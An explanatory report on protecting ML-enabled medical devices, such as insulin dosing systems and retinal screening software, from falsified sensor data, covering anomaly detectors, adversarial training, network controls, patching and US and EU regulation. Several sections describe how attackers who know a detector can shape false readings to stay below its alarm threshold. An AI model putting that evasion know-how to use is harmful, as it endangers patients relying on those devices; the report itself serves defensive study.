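One way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the detector has flagged three readings in a row. If its errors were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125%, or about one alarm a month. They probably aren't, because an unusual meal or an illness can affect glucose for hours, so a detector that is wrong about one reading may well be wrong about the next. Waiting also delays the response by 10 minutes and lets through any attack that lasts for only one or two readings.

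Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond to real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Elnawawy and colleagues cite hospital research that links false alarms to slower responses to later alarms. Hasan and colleagues describe how an attacker could cause alarm fatigue deliberately by triggering false alerts until staff stop trusting the monitor.

### Hardening the model itself

Adversarial training changes the prediction model instead of checking its inputs. During training, developers look for small changes that make the model err, then teach it the correct answers for the altered inputs. Mathematically, they choose the model's parameters *θ* to minimise the worst error an attacker can cause:

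min over *θ* of the average of [max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)]

As before, *F* is the model, *x* is a genuine input, and *δ* is the change to it. *L* measures the model's error against the correct answer *y*, and *ε* is the largest change the developers prepare for.

This suits attacks such as the faint changes to heart recordings, where a cardiologist would still reach the right diagnosis. It is much less useful when the false data describe a different but plausible patient, because the model can't learn to distinguish a false reading from an identical true one unless its other inputs differ.

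Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on genuine data, according to Elnawawy and colleagues. They prefer anomaly detectors partly because a detector leaves the prediction model unchanged.

*ConfGuard* (2026) tested adversarial training on software that predicts when industrial machines need maintenance. The attacker tried to make healthy machines look faulty. The attacker's success rate against the adversarially trained model was only 3.7% when the attack was prepared in advance, but rose to 48.5% when the attacker could use that model to design the changes.

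### Attackers who know about the detector

In *ROAST*, the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who did know could look for false readings that mislead the model but get a low anomaly score. This might be easiest with neural network detectors, because an attacker can calculate how each change to the input would affect the score. Hasan and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack either.

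The assumption may hold for an attacker using a ready-made tool, but it is risky for a product on sale, because an attacker could buy the device and test inputs until they learned what sets off the alarm.

In *ConfGuard*, one detector flagged every input altered by a fixed attack and only 1.9% of genuine ones, but it failed against an attacker who redesigned the changes to stay below its threshold. A check based on the physics of the machine held up better because it limited how far the attacker could move the readings without being caught. *ConfGuard* argues that a learned anomaly score gives no such limit because it has no physical meaning. The result may not transfer directly to medicine, since the physics of a machine are usually better understood than a patient's response to insulin.

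Combining different detectors can also limit how far an attacker can move a system without being detected. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) added TimesFM, a large model trained to forecast many kinds of data, to a detector based on equations for a control system. An attacker who had to evade only the original detector moved the system 0.637 units from its correct state. An attacker who had to evade both, and could test inputs on TimesFM, moved it only 0.007 units, 91 times less. The experiment simulated a general control system, so it doesn't show what would happen with glucose data.

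In one test, the attacker began replaying old sensor data at step 71, and TimesFM raised its first alarm at step 91. At five minutes per step, as in a continuous glucose monitor, that delay would be 100 minutes. The original detector also raised an alarm at step 91 but stopped after step 93, while the replay was still going on.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their insulin safety system against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker altered the dosing software but paused whenever an action would have set off an alarm. With their system, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every simulation. With a system based on equations for the patient's body, glucose left that range in 5,026 of 6,545 simulations. The test is useful, but a more capable attacker would look for harmful actions that didn't set off the alarm.

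These studies suggest that the harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm is a better measure of a detector than its detection rate. For an insulin system, researchers could measure the largest unnecessary dose that an undetected attack can cause. A detector that misses many small changes may be good enough if none of them leads to a dangerous dose.

### What should happen after an alarm?

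An alarm means only that the data look unusual. The cause could be an attack, a faulty sensor or a change in the patient's condition. Faults are probably much more common than attacks, and in either case there is good reason to keep the ML engine from relying on the data. But if the unusual reading is accurate, ignoring it could delay urgent treatment.

The safest first step is usually to measure again. *ROAST* suggests having the patient review the flagged reading or the device repeat the measurement. Repeating it would help with a momentary fault, but a compromised sensor could send another false value. A finger-prick test would avoid that problem. For a retinal photograph, staff could take another picture, preferably with a different camera and computer if the clinic has them.

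The system needs a fallback while it waits for a new measurement. A diagnostic program can withhold its result, as IDx-DR already does when image quality is too poor. A short delay in diagnosis is usually better than a false all-clear.

An insulin pump has no such neutral option. If it keeps following false high readings, it may deliver an overdose. If it stops delivering insulin, the patient's glucose will rise, and Bird and colleagues warn that too little insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The pump could return to a preset background dose that doesn't depend on the CGM, but that dose won't cover a meal.

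Some systems try to correct the dose instead. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that combines safety rules with limits adjusted to each patient. The monitor prevented 54% of hazards in simulations.

KnowSafe, from the same research group, predicts glucose up to two hours ahead and plans a series of doses to bring it back to a safe level. In simulations of faults and attacks on the dosing software, it prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for safety rules alone.

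Those results assume that the sensor data are true. Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker compromises the sensor and the patient ignores the alarm. KnowSafe stopped using the new readings and estimated the patient's glucose from earlier, trusted data. It still prevented 88.7% of hazards, but the share of simulations in which glucose fell below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. The test depended on the detector identifying the attack, so it doesn't show how well KnowSafe works with undetected false readings.

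A fallback can also do harm when nothing is wrong. One system that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison stepped in unnecessarily in 96.9% of simulations that would otherwise have been safe, and created a new hazard in 21.3%. KnowSafe stepped in unnecessarily in 5.4% and created no new hazards. Each simulation covered 12.5 hours, so KnowSafe's rate would be about one unnecessary intervention every ten days.

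The last option is to ask a person, who may know about a meal or an illness that explains the reading. Zhou and colleagues point out that the person may have too little time to take over safely. A patient may be asleep when the alarm goes off, so the system has to keep them safe until they respond. The alert should also include an instruction, such as "Check your glucose with a finger-prick before taking insulin", which is more useful than "anomaly detected" because a patient can follow it without knowing whether the cause is an attack.

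## How can hospitals protect the data's path through the network?

Checks on the model's inputs often miss false data that looks plausible, so hospitals also need to keep such data off the data path. They can limit which machines can connect to the path, encrypt the links and require proof of where each measurement came from. Good evidence shows that many hospitals don't use these protections, but there is much less evidence on how well they work.

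### Finding out what is connected

Hospitals often don't know exactly what equipment they have. Sher Baig, chief executive of Cyber Salus, advises them to record every device down to its software version (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Rob Demain of the security company e2e-assure told Muncaster that much hospital equipment can't run monitoring software and that large parts of the network are invisible.

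To protect an ML engine, the inventory also has to list the devices that supply its data and the computers the data passes through. Staff can use the inventory to see which new CVE records matter to them, though it doesn't block attacks. It goes out of date whenever someone connects an unlisted device, such as a spare monitor.

### Segmentation and zero trust

Network segmentation means dividing a network into segments so that a device can reach only the systems it needs. A firewall between the segments holds a list of permitted connections and blocks the rest. Someone who takes over an internet-connected thermostat then can't send messages to the station that displays patients' heart rates.

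Segmentation does little against an attacker who is already in the target's segment. In a 2019 hospital test, Mirsky and colleagues attached their device to the CT scanner's own network link, so a firewall elsewhere would not have stopped them. Image archives are also hard to isolate because so many machines have to connect to them.

Under zero-trust access, every user and machine has to prove its identity, even on the hospital's own network, and gets only the access it needs. This would keep out an unknown computer plugged into a network socket, but not a clinic computer that an attacker controls, because that computer has genuine credentials. Many old devices can't store credentials, so the hospital has to put a gateway in front of them, and the gateway becomes a target.

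No one appears to have published measurements of how much segmentation reduces attacks on hospitals. *Information technology and medical technology personnel's perception regarding segmentation of medical devices* reports interviews with 18 staff of a county council in southern Sweden. They expected segmentation to improve security but also to create more administrative work.

There is better evidence that segmentation often fails. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, scanned the internet in October 2025 and found thousands of medical systems that outsiders could reach. They blame faulty segmentation for most of the DICOM and HL7 cases that exposed patient data. The team emailed warnings about 5,806 machines to 550 addresses. Four weeks later, a second scan found 1.64% fewer exposed DICOM machines and 3.68% fewer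 exposed HL7 machines.

Hospitals can look for such mistakes by regularly scanning their own IP addresses from outside the network. Brüggemann and colleagues recommend this as a cheap precaution and have released their scanning tools as open source.

### Secure DICOM, HL7 and Bluetooth

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects websites, combines encryption with authentication. The receiving machine proves its identity with a digital certificate, and the hospital can require the sender to do the same.

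Hasan and colleagues list three ways to inject false readings: intercepting unencrypted messages, taking over a gateway and imitating a wireless sensor. Encryption with authentication can stop interception and imitation, but not an attacker who controls the gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt the data to process it.

The DICOM standard includes encryption, digital signatures and a login system, but all are optional. HL7 version 2, the version in common use, has no security features except a login field added in version 2.6. FHIR, a newer standard from the same organisation, uses ordinary web technology and is easier to secure. The table shows what Brüggemann and colleagues found on the internet.

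| Protocol | Services found | Support for TLS | Login checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM | 9,141 | 4.6% | 1,780 services gave access to patient data without a login |
| HL7 | 917 | 0.2% (two services) | No service used HL7's login field |
| FHIR | 1,477 | 33.4% | 242 services gave access to patient data without a login |

The FHIR percentage counts network addresses, because one address can host several services.

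These figures don't measure how often hospitals encrypt data on their internal networks. The scan covered only systems that anyone on the internet could reach, and many of their owners had already made a mistake. Some were decoys that security researchers had set up to study attackers. Of the 26 people who answered the team's questionnaire, 13 volunteered that their system was a decoy.

In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) tried to remove decoys from their scan results, which cut the number of apparent DICOM systems by 39%. Of the 4,021 systems left, 3,979 accepted a connection without a login. Yaben and colleagues warn that an attacker could use DICOM's storage command to add false images to a server that doesn't check permissions.

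HL7 may be more exposed to false data because its main purpose is to send and update records. Brüggemann and colleagues think an attacker could alter data on almost every HL7 service they found. For ethical reasons, neither team tried to change any data.

Many DICOM servers accept connections only from machines that give the right name. This is weak protection because the names travel unencrypted and anyone can copy them. Brüggemann and colleagues found 170 directory servers that gave out such names without requiring a login.

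Encryption can be useful even on internal networks, where it would have helped against the attacks on CT scans and patient monitors. But when a certificate expires, a scanner may suddenly be unable to send its images, and Brüggemann and colleagues suggest that the benefits of encryption on an internal network may not outweigh this risk. A hospital could start by encrypting the few links that supply an ML engine and renew those certificates well before they expire.

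Hospitals have less control over Bluetooth, because the manufacturers of the sensor and the app decide how to protect the connection. Even a secure connection protects the data only until it reaches the phone. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven worked on a 2008 paper about using phones in diabetes care. He told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that he would no longer treat the phone as a trusted device, because it now runs dozens of other companies' apps.

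### Signing data at the sensor

A digital signature can protect a reading all the way from the sensor to the ML engine. The sensor signs the reading with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Unlike TLS, which protects one link at a time, the signature stays with the reading as it passes through the phone and any servers.

Legitimate changes to the data can also invalidate a signature. The gateway for ABMD, the bone density software, removes the patient's identity from each CT file, so a signature on the whole file would no longer match. The scanner could sign the image separately from the header. Or the gateway could check the original signature and add its own, but then the ML engine would have to trust the gateway.

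An attacker could also resend an old image with a valid signature. To prevent this, the receiving system can issue a one-time number for each examination, which the sensor includes in the data it signs.

### Checking that a device runs unaltered software

Device attestation lets a server check what software a device is running. When the device starts, a protected chip calculates a short code from the software and signs it. The server compares this code with the one for the manufacturer's approved version. If someone has replaced the firmware, the codes won't match.

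Attestation at startup can miss an attacker who exploits a flaw while the approved software is running. It also can't catch malicious software that the manufacturer has approved by mistake. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (2026) warns that medical devices typically don't check where their updates come from, so someone who broke into a manufacturer's servers could use those servers to compromise sensors.

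No published figures seem to exist on how many medical devices sign their data or support attestation. Older devices often can't do either. According to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025), many lack the hardware or software even to check that a security update is genuine.

### Monitoring network traffic

An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack in network traffic. It can work from a copy of the traffic, so nobody has to install anything on the medical device. Preuveneers' interview describes medical devices as odd but predictable, which makes unusual behaviour easier to spot. If a bedside monitor has only ever sent data to one central station, a connection to an unknown internet address should raise an alarm.

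The survey *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) describes a detector that was 99.9% accurate on WUSTL-EHMS-2020. This dataset combines network traffic with patients' vital signs and includes attacks that altered data in transit.

A detector's accuracy can be misleading when most of the data is normal. If one record in ten came from an attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate. Intercepting messages can also change their timing or route, and a detector may learn to recognise those changes instead of the false readings. A compromised sensor would send false readings by the usual route, so that detector might miss them.

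*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* points out that WUSTL-EHMS-2020 contains only a few summary measurements and no waveforms. The dataset therefore can't be used to test whether a detector would catch a subtly altered heart recording.

CICIoMT2024 is even less suitable for studying false readings, because it contains no patient measurements. According to *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026), the dataset's traffic comes from 25 real and 15 simulated devices. Most of the attacks flood a device with messages, scan the network or impersonate another machine. The Bluetooth data includes only flood attacks. A high score on this dataset shows that a detector can find attacks that produce conspicuous traffic, but an attacker can alter a glucose reading without producing any.

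Better data would be hard to collect because real attacks of this kind are rare and staging them around patients would be unsafe. Researchers usually add false values to genuine recordings instead.

### Why patching is slow

Many routes into a data path begin with a known flaw for which a patch may exist. An article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event, describes how a patch reaches a hospital. The developers of a shared software component release a corrected version, and the device manufacturer builds it into the product and tests that it is still safe to use. The hospital then has to find a time when it can do without the device, and sometimes an engineer has to visit.

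In one of the article's examples, the developers of DCMTK, a widely used DICOM toolkit, never included a fix in a numbered release. DCMTK was the most common software that Yaben and colleagues identified on exposed DICOM systems, so a delay in releasing its fixes can affect many products.

Hospitals have good reasons not to install patches themselves. *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020), by the US patient safety organisation ECRI, advises against patching medical devices, or the computers that control them, without the manufacturer's guidance. Even tested updates can go wrong. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world, including some in hospitals.

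Old equipment is even harder to patch. Battelle's *The Long Shadow of Old Tech* notes that devices may stay in use for 20 years, which is longer than their operating systems receive updates. Sometimes the source code has been lost.

Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025), in *Patching Up*, interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three manufacturers, and collected data on how 25 devices received updates. They found patching so laborious and costly that they question whether the conventional approach can succeed in healthcare.

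Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that AI is speeding up attackers, so organisations may have only hours between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack.

### The 491-day average

Officials and companies often say that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install a patch. CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) reports that Jennifer Roberts of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funding agency, attributed the figure to industry data. The article also quotes O'Neill, a US health official, who compared the figure with 60 to 90 days in most other industries.

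The figure has since circulated among ARPA-H and organisations connected to it. In a June 2026 announcement published by Hodson (2026), Siemens Healthineers gives 491 days and cites IFP's essay *Operation Patchlight* (2025). *Operation Patchlight* recommends a 2024 ARPA-H presentation for healthcare statistics, and ARPA-H funds the Siemens project. None of these sources specifies which hospitals or devices the figure covers, or how it accounts for devices that never received a patch.

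An average can also hide large differences. Suppose a hospital takes 90 days to patch each of 90 devices and 4,100 days (about 11 years) to patch each of the other ten. The average is (90 × 90 + 10 × 4,100) ÷ 100 = 491 days, although nine in ten devices received the patch within 90 days.

Hospitals shouldn't use the 491-day figure for planning, though it may be roughly right. *To Patch or Not to Patch* cites guidance from the UK's NHS Digital that patching a medical device can take three months after a patch becomes available, which still leaves attackers plenty of time.

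### Equipment that nobody can patch

The approach in the title of Preuveneers' interview is to change everything around such equipment. In *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors* (Zorz, 2026), Evangelos Markatos of the University of Crete says hospitals can disconnect old devices from the internet, put them behind firewalls in their own network segment and monitor their traffic.

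The University of Minnesota also recommends virtual patching, in which a filter in front of the device blocks messages that would exploit a known flaw. The flaw remains in the device, so someone with a USB stick could still exploit it. The filter also cannot recognise an attack on a flaw that nobody has reported.

A device that sends data to an ML engine elsewhere can rarely be isolated completely. A retinal camera with no outside connection, for example, can't send its photographs for analysis. The hospital has to leave one route open and guard it, or replace the camera. Replacement removes the old camera's flaws, but the new one may also stay in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it.

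### UPGRADE and SHIELD

ARPA-H is trying to speed up patching so that hospitals can secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. In May 2024, it launched the Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense (UPGRADE) programme and planned to invest more than $50 million in it. It later chose ten teams and committed up to $43 million, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*.

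ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* divides the work into four areas: a platform for managing fixes, "digital twins" (detailed software copies) of hospital equipment, automatic detection of flaws and automatic development of defences. In Healthcare Brew's *a pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024), programme manager Andrew Carney compares a digital twin to a gym, where staff can test a change before making it on the real network.

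Siemens Healthineers leads one of the ten projects, Secure Healthcare Infrastructure Enhancement and Defense (SHIELD), which has $6.9 million for its first phase. SHIELD will simulate patients, staff and equipment to work out which devices a hospital should patch first and when. If patching a scanner would put it out of use for a morning, for example, the software could suggest other equipment or a different schedule. The partner hospitals range from advanced centres to poorly funded rural ones.

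Galois, which leads another of the projects, reports that the ten teams have held a joint hackathon on problems based on real hospitals. The hackathon is progress, but it doesn't show that any hospital now patches faster. UPGRADE also focuses on ransomware and keeping equipment running rather than on false data.

### Emergencies and small hospitals

Security checks can delay treatment. Preuveneers notes that ward computers often stay logged in for a whole shift, and that hospitals allow "break-glass" access, in which a clinician opens a record immediately and someone reviews the access afterwards. Markatos warns that staff will bypass controls that slow down urgent work. He recommends faster logins and says hospitals should redesign any control that fails in an emergency.

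Break-glass access doesn't usually have to weaken protection against false data, because a doctor in an emergency usually needs to read a record, while injecting false data requires writing to one. A hospital could let clinicians read records freely and still check every machine that sends measurements. These checks could delay staff who need to connect a replacement monitor at once, so the hospital should register its spares in advance.

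The hospital also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Discarding a patient's heart rate because a certificate has expired could be dangerous. The system could show the reading to staff with a warning but keep it from the ML engine.

Small hospitals may struggle most with the extra administration that the Swedish staff expected. A clinic with one retinal camera may have no security staff, so it would depend on its suppliers to set up certificates and firewall rules.

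### Protecting the retinal screening system

Suppose an attacker wants IDx-DR to clear a patient who has diabetic eye disease. The clinic adds the measures one at a time.

| Measure added | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Nothing directly | Every attack, but staff now know which camera and operating system they have |
| Segmentation | Attacks from the clinic's other machines, and malicious emails opened on the camera's computer | Someone installs malware from a USB stick |
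| TLS with certificates at both ends | Changes between the clinic and the data centre, and outsiders posing as the clinic | Malware alters photographs on the clinic's computer |
| Signatures from the camera | Changes to photographs on that computer | Malware changes the result when it comes back |
| Signed results, checked on another device | Changes to the result | Someone replaces the camera's firmware |
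| Attestation of the camera | Replaced firmware | Someone exploits a flaw in the running camera, or the manufacturer approves a malicious update |
| Traffic monitoring | Unusual connections to or from the camera | The camera sends false photographs by the usual route |

The clinic can do some of this alone. With segmentation, staff could no longer read email on the camera's computer, so they might need a second one. Signatures and attestation need changes from the makers of the camera and of IDx-DR. ECRI advises waiting for the manufacturer's guidance before patching the computer.

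A compromised camera that signs its own false photographs is the hardest case. The signature is valid, the photograph hasn't changed since it left the camera, and the network traffic looks normal. The other measures still help, because they force the attacker to get access to the camera itself or to the manufacturer's updates.

The clinic could choose 5% of patients at random and photograph them again with a different make of camera to catch the false photographs. If the attacker had falsified the photographs of 20 patients, the chance of rechecking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 60 patients, it would be about 95%. A mismatch would be a reason to inspect the camera, but not proof of an attack, since two genuine photographs can also give different results. Random rechecks do little for a single targeted patient, who would have only a 5% chance of being rechecked.

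## Who must deal with a weakness in another maker's device?

US law makes each manufacturer responsible for the security of its own medical devices. The FDA advises the manufacturer of an ML-enabled device to plan for weaknesses in the equipment that supplies the device's data. But no US rule clearly requires a glucose meter's manufacturer to warn the manufacturer of a dosing app that uses the meter's readings, or requires the app's manufacturer to watch for flaws in the meter.

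The FDA describes device security as a responsibility that manufacturers, healthcare providers, hospitals and patients share. Each can act only on what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the ML-enabled device | The model, the input checks and the list of compatible products | Plan for false data, and warn users or block a compromised product |
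| Maker of a medical peripheral | The firmware, keys and updates | Find and fix flaws, and publish them |
| Hospital | The network and the timing of updates | Isolate equipment and install patches |
| Patient | The phone, the home network and often the choice of sensor | Install updates and follow clear instructions |
| Maker of a phone or router | The operating system | Issue patches, usually without knowing about the medical use |

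### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to any "cyber device", meaning a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, including Bluetooth and even a USB port that only service engineers use. A Bluetooth glucose meter and a dosing app would therefore qualify, but an ordinary phone or home router would not, because neither is a medical device.

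A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will disclose them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure, and make updates available
- give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device

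The law requires manufacturers to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible", but it sets no number of days for either. The FDA expects the regular cycle to depend on risk, so a connected thermometer might get updates less often than a surgical robot.

The FDA can enforce these duties. Failing to maintain the required processes or provide updates is a prohibited act, and weak security can also keep a product off the market. The agency gives the example of software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The FDA would probably refuse clearance if the manufacturer couldn't show that the alarms were still reliable.

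### What a software list leaves out

The U.S. Code requires manufacturers to give the SBOM to the government but does not require them to give it to customers. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the SBOM up to date and also give it to users in a machine-readable form. It also asks manufacturers to tell the agency whether anyone still maintains each component and when support will end.

An SBOM covers the software in one product. A dosing app's SBOM would include the app's Bluetooth library, but not the firmware in the glucose meter that sends the readings. A company that compared only its own SBOM with new CVE records would miss a flaw in the meter. It would also need a list of compatible products and their versions, and the meter's manufacturer may not supply those details.

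The rules on suppliers don't close this gap. Under the FDA's quality rules, a manufacturer must make sure that its suppliers meet its requirements. That covers a company that sells software to the app's manufacturer, but probably not one that sells a glucose meter directly to the patient and may have no contract with the app's manufacturer.

### Threat models and interfaces in the 2026 guidance

The FDA's current premarket cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers dates from 3 February 2026. Al-Faruque (2026) explains in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the new version replaces references to the agency's old quality rules with references to the new ones. The larger change came in September 2023. A 57-page document then replaced a nine-page one from 2014, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

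The FDA uses the term "medical device system" for a device and everything it connects to, including hospital networks and other devices. It recommends a threat model that covers every element of this system and includes risks from working with other devices. It also recommends that manufacturers explain why they chose their threat modelling method.

The documents should let a reviewer follow data through the whole system. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider describing each communication path's protocol, its authentication method and what happens when a connection fails. They should also explain how they protect data at each handoff, such as when a phone receives a reading by Bluetooth and sends it on by Wi-Fi. A separate "multi-patient harm view" covers attacks that could affect many patients at once.

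The FDA's advice on interfaces addresses false data more directly. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider adding their own protection to a Bluetooth link in case researchers find a flaw in Bluetooth. It also advises them to check that incoming data has the right format and, where appropriate, falls within safe limits. Here it acknowledges that cryptographic checks don't show whether data is valid, which corrects its looser statement elsewhere in the document that authentic data is accurate.

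These are recommendations, so a manufacturer can use another approach that meets the legal requirements. But a company that leaves the glucose meter out of its threat model should expect to be asked why.

### Does a third-party peripheral count?

The answer depends partly on the words "related systems", which the law doesn't define. Read literally, they could include any glucose meter that sends readings to the app. The app's manufacturer would then have to provide updates for a meter it didn't make and can't change.

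The FDA takes a narrower view. Its description of related systems focuses on things the manufacturer controls, such as update servers and its other devices, but also mentions connections to hospital networks. The description begins "among other things", so it could include a third-party meter. But the agency says it looks at related systems only as far as it needs to decide whether the device stays secure when it interacts with them.

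The most sensible reading is that the app's manufacturer has to design the app to cope with a compromised meter but doesn't have to repair the meter. The FDA takes this approach to software updates. It expects the device's design to protect an update's whole route, even when the update travels through equipment the manufacturer doesn't control.

Although section 524B places no duties on the phone's maker, the patient's phone also belongs in the app's threat model because the FDA lists general-purpose computers among the interfaces that manufacturers should consider.

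### Has the guidance answered the 2024 criticism?

Elnawawy and colleagues complained in 2024 that even manufacturers who considered security rarely considered peripherals. Manufacturers had followed the FDA's older cybersecurity guidance for four of the 20 devices they studied. The FDA replaced that guidance in September 2023, after it had authorised all 20, so the criticism applies to practice under the older guidance.

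The current text meets much of it, since manufacturers should now analyse other companies' devices as part of the system. The FDA also recommends testing for "vulnerability chaining", the use of several flaws in sequence, which partly answers the researchers' warning about combined flaws. It is less clear whether a test of one manufacturer's product would include a flaw in a phone made by another company.

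The guidance leaves two of the paper's concerns unresolved. First, the researchers wanted manufacturers to examine how false data affects different patients, because their glucose attack worked much better on some people than others. The multi-patient harm view doesn't address this because it covers attacks on many devices at once. Second, the guidance applies to AI devices but gives no specific advice on evasion attacks or data poisoning.

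One of its examples could even discourage such analysis. The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections unchanged as generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so a manufacturer making one can submit less security documentation. That makes sense for a conventional formula, but retraining an ML model could make the device easier or harder to mislead with false data, even with the same connections.

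A separate FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is meant to cover AI. It is a draft from January 2025, and the agency's website still marked it "Not for implementation" in July 2026. According to Mitra and colleagues, its list of security risks also includes model theft, data leakage and attackers causing a model's performance to drift.

The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Until a final version appears, manufacturers can use the draft to gauge what reviewers may ask, but it isn't settled FDA policy.

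### Hospitals and patients

US hospitals have separate duties under the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data, and to protect it from improper alteration. The rule would cover a falsified heart rate in a patient's record, whichever company made the monitor.

The HIPAA Security Rule has traditionally left hospitals to decide how to reduce these risks. In January 2025, the US health department proposed more specific requirements, including network maps, segmentation and deadlines for installing patches. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it may not cover an app that a patient buys without a provider's involvement.

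Manufacturers can pass some risks to users, but the FDA sets conditions. The manufacturer should know and assess the risk, explain it, and consider whether the user can manage it, particularly if the user is a patient. It should also include managing the risk in usability testing. An instruction to "use a secure phone" would probably fail such a test because many patients couldn't tell whether their phone was secure, whereas a patient can follow an instruction to "update the app before your next dose".

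### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more explicit about combinations. If a manufacturer intends its device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe, including the connections. Manufacturers must also state the minimum IT security measures needed to run their software. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health.

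The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to take appropriate measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors. Providers must also have written agreements with companies that supply components for these systems. A glucose meter that the patient buys separately may not count as a component, so the SBOM problem could recur here.

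The AI Act, as passed in 2024, was to apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

NIS2, an EU directive on network security, covers larger hospitals and device manufacturers. They must manage risks from their suppliers. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. A flaw that nobody has exploited would not normally trigger these deadlines.

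### Who should answer for a wrong dose?

There is a good case for holding the ML-enabled device's manufacturer responsible, because the patient acts on that device's output. The manufacturer chose to accept readings from other companies' products, and compatibility helps it sell the app. It also knows more than anyone else about how the model responds to a false reading. The FDA partly supports this view by making manufacturers responsible for identifying risks in the systems where they expect their devices to operate.

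The app's manufacturer can reply that it has no right to inspect another company's firmware and cannot order a repair. A patient may also connect a new meter without telling anyone. If the manufacturer were responsible for every fault in every compatible product, it might accept readings only from its own sensor, and patients would lose the choice of devices that many of them want.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each company could have done. The meter's manufacturer would be responsible for the flaw. The app's manufacturer would be responsible if it accepted an impossible reading, or kept accepting readings from a meter it knew was unsafe. A believable false reading from a meter that nobody yet knows is compromised is harder to assign, because the app's manufacturer might have had no reasonable way to detect it and the patient would still be harmed.

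In the United States, who pays compensation depends largely on state law and the facts of the case; FDA rules don't decide it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability to the patient by pointing out that an attacker exploited the defect. These rules make it harder for the app's manufacturer to blame the meter, but the patient still has to show that the app itself was defective.

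### Approved lists, contracts and shared testing

Manufacturers can reduce the uncertainty in advance with a list of approved peripherals. To be useful for security, the list has to specify firmware versions as well as models, because a meter might be safe with one version and unsafe with the previous one. The app also has to enforce the list, since few patients will check it again after setting up the system.

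The FDA says manufacturers shouldn't use security controls to stop people from getting their own device data. If a meter came off the list, the app could still show its readings but stop using them to calculate doses.

Advisories are a milder measure. Mitra and colleagues suggest that a company whose device works with third-party cameras could warn users not to connect vulnerable models. Such a warning is easy to issue, but it only helps if it reaches users and they have an alternative. A clinic can replace a camera more easily than a patient can replace an expensive sensor at short notice.

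Contracts could fill the largest gap in the US rules. The meter's manufacturer could agree to tell the app's manufacturer about a serious flaw within, say, two working days, share its SBOM, and give notice before ending support. In return, the app's manufacturer could report suspicious readings. Small companies may struggle to get such terms from a large sensor manufacturer, which might not need their business.

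Shared testing would help app companies that support other makers' devices. Suppose six app companies each want to support the same nine meters. If every company tests every meter, they need 6 × 9 = 54 sets of tests. If a shared laboratory tests each product once against a common security standard, it needs only 6 + 9 = 15. The laboratory would miss faults that occur only when a particular app and meter are used together, so the companies would still have to test the riskiest combinations.

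### A flaw in a glucose meter

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw on 1 March that lets someone nearby alter the readings a glucose meter sends by Bluetooth. One company makes the meter, and another makes an app that uses the readings to recommend insulin doses. The FDA authorised both products after section 524B took effect. Nobody has reported an injury.

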